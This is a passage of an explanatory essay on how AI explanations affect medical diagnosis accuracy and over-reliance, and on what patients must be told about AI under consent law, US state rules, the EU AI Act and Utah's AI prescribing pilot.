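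A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with a standard AI. If the two kinds of lesion are equally common, that is about one more correct diagnosis in every 36. Eye tracking suggested that the dermatologists worked harder when a lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the AI, which is when a good reason would be most valuable.

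Doctors can trust a false AI diagnosis even when it comes with an explanation. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Their favourite explanation was a box drawn around the finding together with a written report. Across all the explanations in the survey, however, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

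### Fluent reasons and lay readers

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments that separated right advice from wrong. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. Before they saw the AI's advice, participants were right 69.7% of the time. Their accuracy changed by these percentage points:

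| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result because the AI was usually right, but it was the most harmful when the AI was wrong. It resembles the persuasive explanation in the invented example. If people responded the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the written explanation would lead to worse results than the diagnosis alone.

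The written explanations rarely described a symptom that wasn't there, but more often overstated an ambiguous one. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation said that one half didn't match the other, which a layperson could look at the mole and agree with. Participants tended to believe even the explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. GPT-4's instructions may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious prompt might do less harm.

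Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how this could affect a consultation. A patient arrives convinced of the AI's wrong diagnosis, and the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also persuade the patient that the AI's is wrong.

### Whether training protects doctors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name a skin disease from a photograph. This was much harder, and without the AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors' expertise helps them resist bad advice.

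That conclusion is only partly justified, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who drops her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one has over-relied on it, but her score stays the same. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only in cases where the AI was right, which suggests that training gives some protection against over-reliance.

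Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, though this difference could be due to chance. But with written explanations, the correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Doctors whose confidence better matches their accuracy can better judge when to ask a specialist.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* cites a less reassuring study of general practitioners, in which only 10% of 50 GPs correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. The paper also cites a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. The specialists felt more confident, but were no more accurate, when a label attributed the advice to an AI.

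Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Those offered accurate advice throughout averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%. In one of those three cases, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing muscle test results that the doctors had never received. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

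### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2026. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

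| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists check the reasoning and catch errors. The table supports this if the steps are compared with a ranked list, which may have made radiologists feel that the right answer had to be one of the five listed.

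The experiment is much weaker evidence that step-by-step reasons help radiologists check a diagnosis if the steps are compared with a short answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as with the short answer. They did better with the steps because they followed right diagnoses more often, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% instead of 75%). They were also at least as likely to follow a right diagnosis when the steps behind it were wrong (94%) as when they were correct (91%), which would be unexpected if they were checking the steps.

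Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two forms. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, though they point out that doing so excluded cases in which the advice mattered more.

### Why the results differ

A reason seems most useful when the reader can check it more easily than redo the whole task. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular pigment network can look for the network. A layperson can look too, but doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be. An intensive-care doctor who reads that lactate was an important factor can confirm the lactate level, but not that it justifies the dose. This explanation would fit most of the findings, although none of the experiments isolated ease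 of checking from the other differences between tasks and users.

The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. Xu and colleagues had some participants make their own diagnosis first and others see the AI's advice first. Among primary care doctors given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the advice came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, though doctors who have already decided may resist good advice as well as bad. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis while late ones made little difference.

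The people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead. In the skin experiment, laypeople who were right only when the AI was right had started at 65.8% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the others.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, asking them to imagine, for example, an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. The clinicians wanted to know which factors had driven the alarm, how certain the model was, and which changes over time had mattered. They had little use for examples of similar past patients when time was short. They could accept an imperfect model if they understood its shortcomings. Whether they kept using it would depend on how often it was right about their own patients.

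The 86 intensive-care doctors got roughly a list of factors, and it didn't change the doses they chose. But the Toronto clinicians wanted reasons partly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and an experiment that measures only doses or diagnoses wouldn't measure that benefit.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to act on an output in their normal work. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

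Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation than physicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. People can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals would help patients decide.

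Kostick-Quenet and colleagues analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators to study trust in a planned model that would predict the survival of people given an implanted heart pump for advanced heart failure. Patients and physicians mainly wanted to know whether the predictions were accurate and whether the training data came from relevant patients, and cared less about how the algorithm did its calculations. The researchers call these two kinds of knowledge "source" and "functional" explainability. Zhu (2026) similarly found that patients value information about an AI device's performance, its regulatory status and whether a health provider oversees it.

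Many people interviewed about the heart pump still wanted to know which factors had shaped an estimate, and physicians wanted this most when the estimate contradicted their own judgement. Some physicians also raised a problem that a list of factors would not have revealed. If every patient in the training data had received the pump, the model could not learn what happens to people who decline it, and a patient deciding whether to have the operation needs to know what happens with and without the pump.

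## What patients are told, and what consent requires

The patients interviewed about the heart pump could say what they wanted to know about its survival model because researchers had told them about the model. Outside such studies, many patients don't know whether AI was used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 16% said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. About one in five of the 16%, or 3–4% of all adults surveyed, said they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

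Doctors report much more use of AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used AI for at least one of 17 listed tasks, and another 9% weren't sure which of these tools their practice offered. The survey counts both groups as having "any awareness or use" of AI, for a total of 81%, but the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81% as the share who use AI in their practices. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

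One survey counts doctors and the other counts patients, and a doctor who uses AI to summarise a study may not use it on anyone's records, so the gap between 72% and 16% doesn't show that doctors are hiding AI from most of their patients. The 46% who don't know are better evidence of poor communication.

Patients say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained lab results, and 56% wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment. Three times as many people wanted more say over AI's use as were comfortable with the say they had. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues found that 96% of respondents at one centre wanted to know if AI interpreted their images, though people who care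 about the subject may have been more likely to fill in the voluntary questionnaire.

The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would lead them to trust and adopt AI. They ranked clear rules on liability first and disclosure last. The ranking does not measure what physicians think they owe their patients.

### How courts decide what a patient must be told

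US states are split about evenly between two legal tests for what a doctor must disclose before treatment (Cohen 2020, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*). Under the older test, which the Supreme Court of Kansas stated in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would have disclosed in similar circumstances. This test is awkward to apply to a new technology, because doctors have not yet settled on what to disclose about it. If few doctors tell patients about AI, a doctor who doesn't mention it meets the standard.

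The other test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. A young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him. The court held that the patient's need for information sets the limits of the doctor's duty to disclose. The doctor must disclose any *material* risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant in deciding whether to have the treatment.

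The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not warn her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. His shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under *Montgomery*, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would find it significant, even if most people wouldn't. The doctor must also discuss reasonable alternatives, although the same court held in 2023 that which alternatives are reasonable depends on professional opinion.

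These cases concerned the dangers of a treatment, not the tools a doctor uses to form advice. Besides showing that her doctor failed to disclose a risk, a US patient must prove that the risk came about and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have refused if told. Suppose a woman isn't told that an AI will read her scan, and it misses her breast cancer. Even if the doctor should have told her, she would have to show that a prudent patient would have refused the AI reading, which is hard if the AI is usually as accurate as a radiologist. Some states also limit the duty to disclose to surgery and other invasive procedures, so there it would not cover most diagnosis.

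### Four things a doctor could disclose

Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumour. The doctor explains that surgery can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but doesn't tell him that she based her recommendation on an AI's analysis of his age, his tumour's size and other facts in his record.

A doctor could tell her patient that she used an AI, but Cohen doubts that existing law requires this, because doctors draw on lectures, journals and past patients without listing them, and an AI can be seen as one more input. The best argument for requiring disclosure treats the AI as a substitute for the doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a patient agreed to surgery by one doctor, and two of his colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the patient could sue. Cohen thinks this comparison is strongest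 if the AI replaces the doctor completely and weakest if the doctor weighs its advice along with everything else.

She could also have told him *how well the AI performs*. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of every 100 men like him for whom it recommends surgery would have lived just as long with monitoring. That figure would help him decide whether the risks of surgery are worth taking, so it is close to what doctors already have to disclose. An AUC would help him much less. But most US courts have refused to make surgeons disclose even their own inexperience, reasoning that only information about the procedure is material. A court that took this view would probably not require doctors to disclose an AI's record either.

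A full list of the factors the AI weighed would probably not change the patient's mind, but learning that one was missing might. If another hospital diagnosed his heart disease and the AI had no record of it, the AI may have overestimated how long he will live and so how much he would gain from surgery. He is the person most likely to notice the omission. A useful disclosure would be short: "It used your age, your scan and your blood tests, and it had nothing about your heart."

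Finally, she could have told him *what goal the AI serves*. If it ranks treatments by survival, as Watson did, its ranking does not account for incontinence. A man who would accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid incontinence has good reason to want to know this. His case under *Montgomery* is stronger if he has already told the doctor about this preference.

US precedent on disclosure covers only some hidden goals. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, a doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing that he planned to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests, "unrelated to the patient's health", that may affect his judgement. Cohen sees a possible parallel if a hospital adopts an AI to cut costs. Rare decisions about doctors whom insurers paid to limit care offer a closer parallel, but few courts followed them.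 Neither line of cases would cover a ranking based on survival, because survival is part of the patient's health. The law comes closest to requiring disclosure when the goal is money, and offers much less when it is a medical goal that the patient doesn't share.

### Whether doctors have a duty to tell

Cohen concludes that a clinician who doesn't tell a patient about an AI will usually not violate existing US consent law. He finds a legal claim more plausible if the patient asks and gets a false answer, if the AI is opaque, if it has an outsized role in the decision, if it serves a goal other than the patient's health, or if the case involves surgery.

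Cohen tests the exception for opacity with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know about that. An opaque AI is different if the doctor has good grounds to believe it works, as she does with an approved drug whose trials she has never read. This suggests a rule that doctors must disclose their use of an AI when they lack good evidence that it works. Under that rule, they would have had to disclose Epic's first sepsis model for years. But Cohen asks why lawmakers who want AI tested wouldn't simply require the tests.

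He takes the same view of the care-management algorithm that predicted cost. He says an ordinary doctor or hospital could not have told patients about a bias that was largely unknown until researchers found it, so he would rather rely on review before such products reach the market. He is right about the bias, but the developer knew that the algorithm's target was cost, and a hospital could have asked what the target was and told patients.

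Cohen is writing about law. Hatherley (2025) addresses the ethical question in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, and argues that doctors have no ethical duty to tell patients they use AI. He rejects four arguments for such a duty. The first is that AI creates risks patients should know about, and the second is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can't use if nobody mentions it. The other two are that patients would find its use material and that concealing it undermines their autonomy. He adds that disclosure could help the people responsible for an AI avoid accountability when it causes harm.

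In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) share some of this concern and want to separate respect for a patient's choices from the duties to help patients and treat them fairly. The distinction matters in the care-management programme, where the sickest Black patients would have missed their places even if the hospital had told every patient that it used AI. This is a strong argument against substituting disclosure for testing, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, because a hospital can do both.

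Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that an AI's role can be a material fact under *Canterbury*. Courts already care who made a decision when one surgeon replaces another, when trainees take part, or when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read. Under Rodriguez's proposed rule, doctors would have to acknowledge an AI once it moves from background tool to "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment. They would not have to explain how it works, and patients would not get a veto or a right to care by humans alone.

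This rule would be easy to follow, and patients would know when there is something to ask about. The prostate case shows its limits most clearly. The man would learn that an AI helped choose surgery, but not that it had no record of his heart disease or that it did not take incontinence into account. He would find out only if he asked and his doctor knew the answers. It is also unclear which software the rule would cover. Software that moves an urgent scan up the queue never offers a diagnosis, but it could determine whose bleeding a radiologist sees in time.

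In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI's diagnosis effectively. To do so, patients need information about the data the AI used about them, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the AI and health professionals. Ploug and Holm break these four kinds of information down into 13 specific requirements. None requires tracing a network's calculations, so Ploug and Holm consider contestability less demanding than many versions of explainability.

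Of these positions, Ploug and Holm's gives factors the most weight, because a patient can't correct wrong or missing data without knowing what the AI used. But their four kinds of information don't include the AI's goal. Alice could confirm that an algorithm was accurate and unbiased and had all her data right, and still not know that it was maximising quality-adjusted life-years. Cohen singles out the goal, though mainly where it conflicts with the patient's health. Rodriguez doesn't require disclosure of either factors or goals, and Hatherley thinks doctors have no general duty even to mention the AI.

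### What US states and the EU require

The federal label for predictive tools was for clinicians, and rules on telling patients have come mostly from the states. Since January 2025, when a California clinic or hospital uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer isn't required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so the patient need not be told about the AI if a doctor approves the draft after a quick glance.

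Texas law is broader. Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to disclose this to their patients. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in a health service or treatment to disclose it by the date they first provide that care, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own in psychotherapy. The California and Texas rules require disclosure that AI was used, but not of its performance, factors or goal.

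The European Union's AI Act has several provisions that could tell patients more, but their start dates have moved. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who learns what | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | People dealing directly with an AI learn that it is one, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| 13 | Hospitals and other users of high-risk systems get instructions covering purpose, accuracy and limits | December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act; August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
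| 26(11) | People learn that a high-risk system from the Act's list is helping to make a decision about them | December 2, 2027 |
| 86 | People whom such a decision seriously harms can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | Originally August 2, 2026; now unclear |

Article 86 is unclear because it sits outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

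The last two articles leave out most diagnostic software. They apply only to a list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, whereas most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. An emergency patient whom an AI sorts into a queue will therefore have a right to be told, but these articles won't give that right to a patient whose scan an AI reads for cancer.

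EU data protection law provides for a fuller explanation, but only when a decision with serious effects is fully automated. The person can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data was actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

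The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. For the 75-year-old patient with the invented risk score, the explanation could be: "With normal blood pressure, your predicted risk would have been 8%, below the 10% at which this hospital raises an alert." She would learn a factor, its effect and the threshold, but not the value judgement behind the 10%.

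This right may apply in medicine even though doctors normally make the final decision. In 2023 the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied on it heavily. A hospital might be in a similar position if its staff nearly always follow a score, but probably not if they often overrule it.

### When disclosure lowers trust

*Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment*, a DataEthics.eu article from the Danish National Center for Ethics, argues that telling patients about AI use protects them, promotes their autonomy and increases trust. Recent experiments cast doubt on whether it increases trust.

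Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 US adults adverts for fictional family doctors. Some participants read that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and the others read that it never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion. This difference between the adverts accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to book. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference, but the penalty for using AI was larger among participants under 45.

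The statement "we never use AI" may have attracted people who dislike AI, so this comparison does not show how disclosure compares with silence. In an earlier experiment, the control group read nothing about AI. *Public Reactions to AI Use by Physicians* reports that average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 in that group, compared with 3.32 when doctors used AI for administration and 3.16 when they used it for diagnosis. Some penalty for disclosure therefore remains, at least when people are judging an unfamiliar doctor from an advert, with much less information than a patient who has known her doctor for ten years.

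Under *Canterbury*, these results favor telling patients about the AI, although they could seem to justify keeping quiet. If people choose differently once they know about the AI, that is evidence that they find it significant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test concerns a reasonable person, and some participants may have wrongly assumed that AI makes doctors worse. Cohen also notes that whether patients find AI significant depends partly on the law, since they may care less about it once doctors mention it routinely.

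The penalty also gives doctors a reason not to disclose voluntarily. A doctor who discloses may lose patients to one who uses the same software without telling them. Requiring every doctor to disclose would remove this disadvantage, although some patients might still distrust the advice they get.

The adverts said only that the doctor used AI, which is roughly what Texas requires. More specific information may have a different effect. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Average trust in the decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, this difference disappeared if the doctor examined the images before looking at the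 AI's output. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. Xu and colleagues' skin experiments give that concern some support, so patients here are responding to something that matters.

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) compared a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator and a doctor with AI. They told 1,185 US adults that a calculator uses simple maths and can easily explain its predictions, while an AI can't always explain the rules it used. Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting a recommendation rather than distrusting it were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator. The odds of being likely to follow it were only 16% lower, so people may act on advice they don't much trust. The largest group preferred the doctor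 with a calculator. This fits the idea that patients value a glass-box model, but the two tools also differed in name and familiarity, and the survey dates from 2024.

Telling a patient that an AI disagreed with their doctor may damage the patient's trust in the doctor more than saying an AI was used. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a study of 135 adults who had a short online therapy session with a chatbot playing a human doctor. Participants found the "doctor's" assessment more credible when a second AI agreed with it, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when the second AI disagreed. A doctor who overrules an AI therefore has a reason to hide the disagreement, though a patient deciding on prostate surgery might well want to know about it.

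### Prescriptions without a clinician in between

Utah now lets AI handle some prescriptions without a doctor between it and the patient, although most of this debate assumes there is one. In 2026 the state let an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A second pilot began on October 5, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

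These patients have gone to an AI for a prescription, so telling them that AI was used would add little. Unlike the man in *Perna*, they aren't expecting someone else. They need to know the doctor's role, which changes during the pilot. A doctor approves the 50th patient's cream before she gets it, reviews the 300th patient's afterwards, and may never see the 600th patient's case. "A physician oversees this service" is true for all three, so a patient couldn't tell from it whether a doctor will review her case, or when.

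Performance also matters more when nobody checks each prescription, and the first stages of the pilot could provide figures to disclose. If doctors approve all of the first 100 prescriptions unchanged, the true share that a doctor would change could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without a change, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild cream, but it would be more worrying for a heart drug that a patient takes for years.

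The patient is also the main check on whether the facts the AI used are correct. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example, so a prescription may depend on whether the patient is pregnant. A doctor might ask a follow-up question if she hesitates, but an AI that works from a form may have only the answers she typed. If she can see the facts it used before she accepts the prescription, she can correct a mistake.

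The AI's goal is limited to finding the best skin treatment on the list it is allowed to prescribe from, but patients with severe acne may do better with tablets, which aren't on that list. Under *Montgomery*, a British doctor would have to discuss tablets with them if they were a reasonable alternative. An AI service could meet the same standard by telling patients what it can't prescribe and when to see a doctor instead.

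US law is less clear about who would owe her this information, because courts have generally placed the duty on the physician, not the institution. Cohen discusses an exception from Utah, where a hospital let staff move a badly injured child with a ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The machine failed, and the child died. In 2012 the state's Court of Appeals held that a hospital that authorises unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. Few courts have built on the decision, but a patient harmed by an AI's prescription could argue that the company offering the service has a similar duty.
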